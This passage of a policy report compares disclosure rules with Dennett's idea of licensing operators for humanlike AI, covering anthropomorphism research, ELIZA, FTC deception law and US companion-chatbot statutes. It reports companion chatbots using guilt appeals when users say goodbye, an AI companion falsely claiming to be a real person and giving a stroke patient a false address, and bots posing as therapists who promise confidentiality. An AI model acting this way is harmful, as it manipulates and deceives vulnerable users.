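# Disclosure rules and licensed operators for humanlike AI

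## Humanlike AI and two ways to govern it

Humanlike AI systems are programs that companies present with some features of a person, such as a name, a voice, or a way of talking about feelings. The most familiar are chatbots, which answer in ordinary language and can converse with the same user for months. Suppose a woman opens a chatbot app after four days away and says she is back. The chatbot replies, "I missed you. I kept wondering how your interview went." An ordinary chatbot computes nothing for a user between her messages, so it was not wondering about the interview. A legislature that objects to this reply could write any of four different rules.

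| Kind of rule | What the company must do | What becomes of "I missed you" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity notice | State that the user is dealing with an AI system and not a human being | The line stays, under a banner with that statement |
| Feature disclosure | State that a particular humanlike feature is a designed effect | The line stays, with a statement that it reports no feeling |
| Limits list | Publish what users cannot rely on the system to do, much as a drug leaflet lists side effects | The line stays; the list covers other matters, such as missed signs of a crisis |
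| Feature ban | Leave the feature out | The line goes |

The woman may not need an identity notice, since she installed the app and knows that no human is typing. But she may not know whether a program of this kind can miss anyone, and she can learn that only from the feature disclosure.

Feature disclosure is probably also the hardest of these rules to carry out. A company picks its chatbot's name and voice and could label each of them, but it does not write the individual replies. Developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer a prompt, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes an evaluation of companion apps in which evaluators marked 171 instances of humanlike presentation. They found 67 in the interface and 84 in the model's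 output, and could not place the other 20. To disclose humanlike features in the output, a company would need either one general statement covering every expression of feeling or software that detects such sentences as they appear. A feature ban runs into the same problem. JCOTS suggests a compromise in which the default chatbot uses no personal pronouns or simulated empathy, and users can opt out of that default.

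The limits list covers what happens if the woman relies on the app. One entry could come from a study that JCOTS describes, of how chatbots respond to adolescents in mental health emergencies. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots, which people build or use for a continuing social or emotional relationship.

All four rules bind the company, but another approach regulates the person who uses the system. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who also wanted companies to admit that humanlike touches are fake, proposed licensing people who operate AI systems after training them to resist treating the systems as persons. Licensing suits work in which one person's misplaced trust harms somebody else. For example, a patient has no say in how much her doctor trusts a diagnostic program. Licensing would do little for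 the woman with the app unless the state also required a licence to chat with an AI system.

In Dennett's proposal, an "operator" is a person working with a machine, but many American statutes use the word for the company. One of the two Virginia bills that JCOTS examined would have applied to any "operator" with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, which would have excluded individual professionals such as doctors. The rest of this report uses "operator" in Dennett's sense and "provider" for the company that makes an AI system or offers it to the public.

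### Humanlike features and anthropomorphism

The two approaches act on different things, for which researchers have separate names. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reserves "humanlikeness" for design choices that imitate human characteristics or behaviour. It uses "anthropomorphism" to mean people attributing human qualities to a thing, whatever its designer intended.

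Anthropomorphism and humanlike features can each occur without the other. Drivers see a sad or happy face in a pair of headlights. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described pursuit, fear and escape. A login form that shakes when the password is wrong copies a human gesture, but hardly anyone mistakes the form for a person. Díaz and colleagues point out that a humanlike feature can still do harm when it fools nobody, because it may lead users to expect abilities that the system lacks. A rule about features can therefore remove only some of the occasions for anthropomorphism. Training would have to address the tendency itself, and only a few people would receive the training.

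Chatbots often produce language that can lead people to see them as humanlike. The examples in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) include "You can't ignore me forever!" from the companion app Replika and "I don't want to talk to you anymore" from Microsoft's Bing Chat. A reply from Anthropic's Claude 3 opened with a stage direction about taking "a digital deep breath".

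It is not entirely clear which of these cues matter most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on the question. In one, people saw a chatbot with a human name and an informal style as more humanlike than a machine-like version, but the design did not separate the effect of the name from that of the style. Another found that replacing "the system" with "I" did not raise anthropomorphism overall. In a third, language expressing shared feeling made a chatbot seem more human when it was explicitly identified as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. A law that bans the word "I" but allows sympathetic language may therefore restrict the less important cue.

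### ELIZA and the social rules people apply to machines

People showed this tendency long before chatbots could hold a real conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that conversed by typed text. ELIZA had no representation of what the conversation was about. It searched the user's sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, and tried to match the sentence to a template attached to that word. One template matched any sentence in which "me" came somewhere after "you". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program took the text between those two words and inserted it into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" When it found no keyword, it replied with a phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

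ELIZA's best-known set of templates imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects a patient's statements back to the patient. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can claim ignorance without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and so supplied the understanding that the program lacked.

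Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some ELIZA users were very hard to convince that the program was not human. A notice might have helped them. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is his recollection of one person, and it does not prove that she believed something was listening, since people also want privacy when they write a diary. Still, she treated the exchange as intimate even though she knew ELIZA was a program.

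Researchers call it the "ELIZA effect" when users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanism justifies. It is debatable how far ELIZA's case applies to present systems, which run on large language models (programs that generate text by predicting likely continuations). The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that the impression of talking to somebody soon wore off with ELIZA, but that nothing disrupts it with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance may strengthen the effect without making the user's belief more accurate.

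Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, studied the question in laboratory experiments in the 1990s. He and his colleagues had experienced computer users work with a tutoring program and then rate it. Participants gave kinder ratings when they entered them on the same computer than when they used a different one, much as people soften criticism in person. Related experiments found that people confided in a computer after it had "confided" in them, favoured machines on their own "team", and applied gender stereotypes to synthetic voices. Participants applied these social rules even though they knew they were dealing with machines. The finding has limits, however. Díaz and colleagues cite later work in which people used different scripts with AI than with each other.

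### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026 by its provider OpenAI's own count, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). In the United States, an independent Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In 2024, 33% used chatbots, though the question was worded slightly differently. An earlier Pew survey, cited by JCOTS, found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots.

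People's reasons for using chatbots affect whom each kind of rule would cover. Ten per cent of adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among employed adults, 38% said they used them for tasks at work. Licensing everyone who consults a chatbot on the job would therefore cover more than a third of the American workforce, so a workable scheme would have to be limited to particular jobs.

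Rules that cover only companion chatbots miss much of the emotional use of AI, which happens on other systems. Only 3% of the adults whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed used Character.ai, which is built around invented personalities. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that people who sought emotional support from AI mostly used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and that 5% used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS concludes that a legal line between companion chatbots and other chatbots serves little purpose.

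### The worries and the claimed benefits

People may trust an AI's advice when they shouldn't. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, summarised in a review by Freire and colleagues, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave let people consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles and secretly varied its accuracy. Good advice improved scores, but faulty advice pushed them below those of people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made participants more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike features cause this deference, and another study in the same review gives some reason to doubt it. Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with knowledge and reasoning took more of its advice, while those who credited it with feelings took, if anything, slightly less. If that pattern holds,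 disclosing that "I missed you" does not express a real feeling would do little about bad medical advice, and the limits list would be more useful.

Disclosing that an AI's feelings are feigned has more to do with emotional dependence. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes a man named Mike who lost his companion, Anne, when the app Soulmate closed in 2023. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he told a researcher. Attachment can also turn into a sense of duty. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum and found users who looked after the chatbot's supposed needs, sometimes before their own. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, includes an account of a character that "responds as though it is upset"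 when the user mentions going away.

Forum posts show that such dependence exists, but not how common it is. A study of 1,131 Character.AI users found lower well-being among those who came for companionship, especially if they used it heavily or confided a great deal. Users with few friends offline were also more likely to come for companionship, so they may have been lonely before they started using the chatbot.

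The evidence on manipulation is more direct, because researchers can watch what an app does when a user tries to leave. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors examined how companion apps respond to a goodbye. Many apps appealed to guilt or curiosity, which made users stay longer and write more, in some cases raising their activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. One app in the study, Flourish, used none of these tactics, which Freire and colleagues take as a sign that providers can build companions without them. Saying "I missed you" is a similar tactic. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, all the apps evaluated expressed pining or vulnerability from early in the conversation, and that show of attachment later served as a pretext for expressing hurt when the user said they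 would stop.

The case for humanlike design rests on ease and comfort. People already know how to talk, so they don't have to learn commands to use a conversational system. A friendly manner can make it easier to ask a question that feels foolish, or to rehearse a hard conversation. Some studies in the JCOTS report found less loneliness, depression and anxiety among users, but most were small and lasted days or weeks. In one longer study, of chatbots built to treat mental health conditions, the improvement seen after two months had almost disappeared after three. In the Pew survey, 8% of American adults thought chatbots helped their happiness, 5% thought they hurt it, and 36% saw no difference.

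The same feature often creates both the benefit and the hazard. Conversational cues that make users feel more connected also increase their intention to buy, which benefits the seller but may not benefit the customer. Freire and colleagues therefore want the setting to determine how humanlike an AI may be, with less humanlikeness allowed in medicine, teaching and companionship than in low-stakes services. They accept that removing it entirely may be neither feasible nor desirable.

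### The cases

No legislature appears to have enacted either of Dennett's proposals as he made them, so the evidence has to come from similar measures and related studies. For disclosure, these are American laws that make chatbots identify themselves as AI, which require much less than he proposed, and experiments on people who received such a notice. New York's rules for minors are also relevant because they forbid humanlike features that Dennett would have had companies disclose. For licensing, the closest match is an Illinois law that reserves therapy for licensed professionals, although the licence certifies skill as a therapist, not scepticism towards machines. The European Union's AI Act combines public notices with training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, so both approaches can be compared within one statute. Studies of trained people working with AI and robots bear on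 the assumption behind any licence, that training can weaken the pull of humanlike machines.

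## Daniel Dennett's call to disclose that humanlike features are fake

Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University, made his case in "What Can We Do?", an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*. WIRED magazine printed an adapted version as *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019). It opens with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote in 1950 that thinking machines were "helpless by themselves" and that the danger lay in people using them to control other people.

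### The argument of 2019

Dennett concluded that "we're making tools, not colleagues". A colleague, in his sense, is an agent that can respond to reasons. The AI of 2019 extracted patterns from what humans had written and had no goals of its own. His example was IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not hold the general conversation that IBM's advertisements suggested. He thought the main danger of such limited systems was that people might mistake them for fully humanlike ones.

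This part of the argument is now the most dated. Language models can hold the conversations that Watson could not, and companies use them as agents that carry out long tasks. Dennett did hedge, writing that machines did not "(yet)" have goals. But the case for disclosure does not require machines to lack goals altogether. A system that pursues goals competently may still feel nothing when a user stays away, in which case "I missed you" would be false.

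He then argued that humanlike touches win more trust than the tools deserve. He blamed the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation. Because the test rewards fooling the judges, developers learned to cover gaps in ability with "cutesy humanoid touches". As evidence, he cited ELIZA and the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the test, in which simple tricks fooled intelligent people who knew little about programming.

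The argument needs evidence that people follow the program's advice, but the contest shows only that they can mistake a program for a human. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer, in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. The robot had significantly more influence when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. This seems to conflict with the finding by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that people who credited ChatGPT with feelings took, if anything, slightly less of its advice. Both results could hold if people do small favours for a machine that seems to want them but don't think it is better informed.

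Dennett then pointed out that people were starting to make life-or-death decisions largely on the "advice" of systems whose workings nobody can follow in practice. He argued that anyone who encourages people to trust a system more than it warrants should therefore be morally and legally accountable. This principle covers much more than humanlike features, since a confident tone or a flattering test score can also inflate trust. He therefore wanted lists of systems' limits far longer than the "comically long" lists of side effects in American drug advertisements, with heavy penalties for manufacturers who "overlooked" flaws.

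Dennett was less specific about the humanlike features themselves. He asked for "a candid acknowledgment that humanoid embellishments are false advertising", which he described as a change of attitude among people who work in AI. He drafted no notice for users. Later in the essay he imagined designers who "launder" the phony touches out of their products, which is closer to a feature ban. A company that admits to false advertising would also normally have to stop it rather than label it. Feature disclosure is the milder reading of his proposal, and it lets users keep the comfort and ease that humanlike design can bring.

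Dennett worries about grave decisions, so his argument supports listing an AI system's limits more than it supports disclosing that its humanlike features are fake. His 2019 essay hardly discusses emotional dependence, a harm that disclosing fake features is more useful against.

### From the 2017 book to "counterfeit people"

Dennett had made some of these demands in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), a book about the evolution of minds. Near its end he warned that people would give thinking tools authority far beyond their competence. He wanted advertisements to list a system's known gaps, and made the same comparison to drugs. He also proposed jail for people who create or use an AI that impersonates a human being. In the 2019 essay he left out the prison terms and put more weight on liability, which would lead licensed operators and their insurers to press companies to reveal weaknesses.

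In 2023 Dennett returned to the subject, much more angrily, in *The Atlantic*. *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the essay at length. Dennett called AI systems that can pass for people online "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted to outlaw making them and passing them along. He also proposed a watermark modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that many photocopiers recognise. Manufacturers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects the watermark and warns the user. Anyone who disabled it would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable for misuse of their products.

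Dennett's target changed between 2019 and 2023, as did the punishment. The 2023 proposal is aimed at counterfeit people, which deceive users about whether they are dealing with a human. A watermark or an identity notice addresses that deception. A companion chatbot that openly calls itself an AI and then says "I missed you" is not passing for a human, so the 2023 proposal would largely not cover it, although the 2019 complaint about humanlike touches still applies.

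In *Counterfeit digital persons*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023) doubts the comparison with money. He argues that counterfeit coins mainly hurt the ruler, who wanted to control the currency in which people paid taxes. They sometimes helped trade when genuine coins were scarce. Governments abolished the death penalty for forgery in the nineteenth century as power passed to parliaments. He also warns that fear of deception can lead governments to go too far, for example by building a surveillance society to check who is human. He still wants legislators to consult experts and start drafting careful laws. His warning applies more to the 2023 proposals than to feature disclosure, which requires nobody to prove that they are human.

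### "I missed you" under American consumer law

"False advertising" is also a legal claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national law against deceptive business practices. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* explains that, under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. Implied claims and half-truths count, and a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority.

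Taken literally, "I missed you" is a representation that the chatbot had a feeling while the user was away. The test also covers practices, and training a companion chatbot to greet users this way is a practice, so the provider would have trouble disowning the greeting on the grounds that no employee wrote it. It would have even more trouble disowning an advertisement that promised a companion who cares.

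It is harder to show that the line misleads a reasonable consumer. The woman with the app may hear it as she would a line from a game character, and no adult believes a doll that says "I love you". The FTC would need evidence, probably from a survey, that a significant minority of users believe the chatbot felt something. A case about children would be easier, because the 1983 statement judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group.

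De Freitas and his colleagues found that emotional appeals at goodbye made users stay longer. Materiality in a deception case also depends on why the appeals work. Users may stay because they believe the chatbot is hurt, or because it feels rude to leave mid-conversation. Diners tip a friendly waiter without believing that he is their friend. Researchers would have to ask users what they believe and compare how believers and non-believers respond to separate these explanations.

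A feature disclosure beside the line would probably defeat the claim, but one deep in the terms of service probably would not, since few reasonable people read the terms mid-conversation.

The FTC may not want to bring such a case anyway. The law firm Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower enforcement policy under the Trump administration. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation. The FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. A case about the advertisement for a companion who cares would fit that policy more easily than a case about a sentence the chatbot produces by itself.

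By contrast, under a newer FTC proposal, a draft policy statement published in July 2026, customers may reasonably expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate outputs, as SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias* reports. The draft is about companies that steer answers towards undisclosed ideological aims, and the reported passages do not mention feigned emotion. Still, if every output carries an implied promise to aim at the truth, a chatbot that says "I missed you" seems to break that promise. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Other opponents call the draft unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026). A provider defending its chatbot's affectionate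 language could raise the same objection.

### What complainants and states allege

Complaints to the FTC about chatbots have mostly relied on statements that are easier to check than a feeling. In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) and two other advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, which makes Replika. In its announcement, TJLP (2025) accuses Luka of deceptive marketing and product design, including advertising aimed at vulnerable people. The complaint also alleges faked testimonials and manipulative sales tactics, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. A faked testimonial would be deceptive in any product's advertising. The allegation about design is closer to Dennett's point, but the FTC does not appear to have published a finding on it.

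A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) filed another complaint in June 2025 with the FTC and authorities in every state. CFA's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* (2025) describes chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as mental health professionals. Some promised users confidentiality. But the platforms' terms let the companies use what users typed for AI training and advertising, according to the passages of the complaint that 404 Media quotes. The coalition treats these terms as evidence of the deception rather than as a disclosure that corrects it.

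In a February 2026 letter to the FTC, the US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) described the case of a Mr Wongbandue, whose ability to focus had declined after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet. If the account is right, we don't need a theory of mind or a survey to know that those assurances were false and that they matter. The same is true of a false promise of confidentiality. It is harder to establish whether an AI's "I missed you" is false, and whether it matters if it is.

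The FTC has also demanded information about companion chatbots from Meta, OpenAI and other companies. It called this a study, not an enforcement action, according to eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*.

On 14 October 2026 Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They also allege that the chatbot pretends to be compassionate while it preys on vulnerable people. In a news release quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, the office of Idaho's attorney general says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to "feign human compassion and connection".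 Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused it of posing as a "fake friend" to users. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* also reports an allegation that OpenAI misled users about the risks of a chatbot that mimics human relationships.

The allegation about safety testing is an ordinary deception claim, because it concerns what a company told the public about its product. It matches Dennett's demand for penalties for manufacturers that hide flaws. The allegation of feigned compassion is closer to what he called "false advertising", but the states combine it with claims about dangerous medical advice, self-harm and violence, so even if they win, a court may never decide whether feigned compassion is deceptive on its own.

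No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Arab News notes that the incidents may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer. The suits could end without a ruling, as a trial over teenagers and social media did that August when Meta agreed to settle for $18 billion.

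### Can anyone half-serious tell the difference?

Peter Hankins, who writes about philosophy of mind, argued in reply to Dennett's essay that the danger is small. In Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed*, he grants that people sometimes seem rather easily convinced that a machine has a mind. But he thinks people who play along with a contest chatbot, or pretend that Siri is a thinking being, could easily tell the difference if they were even "half-serious". If he is right, a feature disclosure would add nothing to what users already know, and "I missed you" would not be deceptive under the FTC's test because it would mislead no reasonable consumer.

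Hankins was writing about the chatbots and voice assistants of the time, which people could recognize as machines within a few sentences. Mr Wongbandue seems to have been entirely serious about meeting his companion. But he was recovering from a stroke, and one such case doesn't show that most users are confused. Hankins is probably right that most people who install a companion app know what it is.

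The better reply is that knowing a chatbot is a machine does not determine how people respond to it, as Nass's experiments showed. Díaz and colleagues conclude from such research that digital literacy alone does not prevent anthropomorphism. Babel and colleagues cite a similar argument by the philosopher Marchegiani that users can misapply social norms to a chatbot even when they know what it is. For instance, a user might feel she should apologize to an app for not messaging it for four days.

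This reply also creates a problem for Dennett's proposal. If people react the same way after learning that they are talking to a machine, they may also react the same way after learning that its feelings are fake. Experiments are needed to determine whether disclosing fake features changes what users do.

### Real and fake in Dennett's own theory

Some readers think Dennett had no grounds for calling an AI's humanlike features fake. His "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player uses it when she reasons that the computer wants to protect its queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires to the extent that this strategy works on it, and that it needs no further inner ingredient. So if treating a chatbot as a friend helps someone predict and use it, it is not obvious what the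 chatbot lacks. A commenter at Daily Nous made this argument and doubted that Dennett had left himself "much principled ground to stand on".

In Conscious Entities, Hankins makes a historical version of the charge. He suspects that Dennett would once have called agency a matter of explanatory stances, with fuzzy edges rather than a sharp boundary to defend. He recalls that Dennett worked with the roboticist Rodney Brooks on Cog, a deliberately humanoid robot, and that the strategy looked to him like "fake it till you make it".

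Schliesser answers that Dennett counted all persons as intentional systems, but not all intentional systems as persons. Personhood is a moral or legal status, and we can predict a thing's behavior from its apparent desires without granting it that status. A commenter at Daily Nous adds that the intentional stance works on ChatGPT only up to a point, and that Dennett explained pain and consciousness by other means.

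That is a good answer about persons, but "I missed you" is a claim about a feeling, which Dennett's own method can also test. If a friend had missed the woman during her four days away, she would expect the friend to have acted differently, for example by calling her or checking for messages. If we suppose that an idle chatbot missed her, we can predict only that it will say so when she returns, and nothing about what it did during those four days. By the standard of the intentional stance, that one prediction is a poor reason to credit the chatbot with the feeling.

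A system that kept running and changed its activity because she was absent would be harder to dismiss. The difference between real and feigned may therefore be a matter of degree, and the line between them could move as companies build different systems. Dennett's theory allows for this, but a statute would need to list the claims it covers, and that list would need updating from time to time.

### Separating humanlike features from fluent language

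A company has to know which features of its products are humanlike before it can disclose them. Díaz and colleagues, who work at Google, asked 30 American technology workers about this problem in seven focus groups in October and November 2023. The participants included engineers, designers, product managers and policy analysts. The researchers did not define "humanlike" for them, and asked them to respond to statements such as "there are clear guidelines" for assessing humanlikeness in their work.

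The workers did not agree on what counted as humanlike. Some mentioned apologies and sensitivity to the user's mood, which a disclosure rule could plausibly target. Others mentioned good grammar, jokes, or the ability to revise a text with the user in small steps. One content manager found ChatGPT more human because it made the same comma errors as people. A product manager counted Tesla's self-driving, which involves no conversation. A designer called the humanlike feel of generated documents "an inherent byproduct" of training on human writing. One engineer doubted that anyone could write guidelines and asked, "how can you even define what it is to be human?"

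If humanlikeness includes all of this, a company would have to label every sentence its chatbot writes, and users would soon ignore the labels. But the study is weaker evidence that no line can be drawn, because only four participants had worked on training models, and all of them were speaking a year after ChatGPT's release, when few conventions existed. Providers also control some conversational habits. Díaz and colleagues note that some developers, including Anthropic, have deliberately kept their chatbots from apologising.

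Babel and colleagues try to distinguish systems by what a system claims about itself, not by how human it sounds. In their four-level framework, "agency" means acting independently towards a goal, and "selfhood" means having a lasting identity with emotions, beliefs or desires.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | Where the framework might allow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A robot vacuum cleaner that does not speak | Cleaning, deliveries, search and rescue |
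| 1 | Humanlikeness, with an open statement that it is a machine | "I am just a robot" | Most applications |
| 2 | Humanlikeness and agency, with no correction | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Exercise coaching, learning tools for children |
| 3 | Selfhood | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

A single sentence can change a system's level. A silent vacuum cleaner is at Level 0, but if it says "I love to vacuum!" it claims a humanlike voice, an "I" and a capacity for love, which moves it to Level 3. If it then adds a feature disclosure, saying that it is a robot and cannot really love things, it drops to Level 1. Babel and colleagues place Replika at Level 3 because it claims to "love" and "miss" its users, and say that deception in such a system should require justification.

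The framework narrows but does not remove the problem that the technology workers described. It narrows it because neither correct grammar nor comma errors count as claims about a self. But the word "I" can be enough for Level 2, so most chatbots would be at that level until they corrected themselves. The levels also depend on what the system claims, not on what the user believes, so a correction that nobody reads would lower the level and leave the user just as mistaken. The framework is a workshop draft and calls for empirical work on which uses people find acceptable.

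It also departs from Dennett by accepting some deception. Babel and colleagues would let a system claim feelings if a life depended on it, provided the user had consented beforehand in a dialogue explaining the methods and risks. A chatbot talking to someone on a ledge could say "I will miss you if you die" without adding that this is untrue. The consent dialogue would in effect serve as the disclosure, but a person in crisis may have had it months earlier or not at all, so the arrangement would be least reliable in the emergencies it is meant for.

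In *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger offer another way to sort humanlike features. They use "anthropomorphism" for a machine's design as well as the user's reaction to it. In "dishonest anthropomorphism", features exploit people's habits of reading one another and so give a false impression of the machine. The idea builds on earlier legal scholarship about robots and privacy, in which a robot turns its eyes away while another sensor keeps recording. People in the room relax because averted eyes normally mean that nobody is looking. The gesture would be honest, and even useful, if the robot stopped recording when it looked away.

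Under this approach, a humanlike cue needs no disclosure if it tells the user something true about how the machine works. The woman's chatbot could greet her with "I remember that you had an interview" if the app had stored that fact, but "I kept wondering how your interview went" would still need a disclosure.

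## American laws that make chatbots say they are not human

Most American chatbot laws require a notice that the user is not talking to a human. Legislatures have not tried to sort honest humanlike features from dishonest ones. The laws differ in which chatbots they cover, what triggers the notice and how often it must appear, and these details determine whether a particular user sees one.

### California's bot law of 2019

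California's first law on bots that pose as people, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), has been in force since 1 July 2019. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automated. The law bans using a bot to communicate with a person in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" if whoever uses the bot also means to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability, and the law imposes no duties on web hosts or internet providers.

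These conditions exclude many chatbots. For example, a mattress shop's chatbot might call itself Kate and let customers think it is an employee. If everything it tells them about the mattresses is true, the shop has misled them about Kate's identity but arguably not about the content of the messages, so the shop may not have to disclose that Kate is a bot. The law is even less likely to cover a companion app that openly presents itself as AI, because its provider does not intend to mislead anyone about what it is.

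The law sets no penalty of its own and gives deceived people no right to sue. Regulators and plaintiffs might try California's unfair competition law instead, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firm briefings, but they would presumably still have to prove intent. In 2025 two Assembly members proposed amending the disclosure law, but a committee shelved their bill that August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

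### New York's companion law

New York's law does not require intent. It took effect on 5 November 2025 and was the country's first law on companion chatbots, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The definitions, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, limit it to systems designed to simulate a lasting human or humanlike relationship. Such a system must remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes customer service systems, companies' internal tools, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

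That last exemption could be important because people who seek emotional support from AI mostly use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* interprets the definition as covering any chatbot that acts as a companion, whatever its provider built it for. But the definition depends on what a chatbot is designed to do, and OpenAI could argue that it designs and markets ChatGPT mainly for finding information and getting work done.

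The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires covered providers to give users a spoken or written notice "that the user is not communicating with a human", even if no one would mistake the chatbot for a person. Providers must give the notice at the beginning of an interaction, though this "need not exceed once per day", and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Providers must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

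Only the attorney general can sue under New York's law, by asking a court to stop a violation and seeking up to $15,000 for each day it lasts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* (2025) directs the money to a suicide prevention fund. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them that the law was in force.

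New York also considered a rule much closer to feature disclosure. In March 2025, Assembly member Vanel introduced a separate bill, the New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025). Its notice would have told users that the companion is a computer program and is "unable to feel human emotion", according to Plainstamp's *New York AI Companion Models*, a guide to disclosure wording. Plainstamp treats this bill as the enacted law, and Morrison Foerster also describes the statement about emotion as part of New York's notice, but Section 1702 contains no such statement.

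The bill's version of the notice included words that would have contradicted the chatbot when it told the woman "I missed you". The enacted notice does not contradict the greeting, because a dog is not human either and can miss its owner. The bill's version would also have covered every other expression of feeling in the model's output with a single standing sentence.

### California's SB 243

California's companion law, in force since 1 January 2026, probably covers more systems than New York's but requires fewer notices. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so a provider gains little by claiming a more businesslike purpose. Customer service and productivity bots are exempt only if people use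 them for nothing else, and people use ChatGPT for many other purposes. The law also exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion.

The provider must notify adults only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". The notice must make clear that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", but the law does not specify when the provider must give it or require the provider to repeat it. The provider of an app that plainly presents itself as AI may therefore not have to notify adult users.

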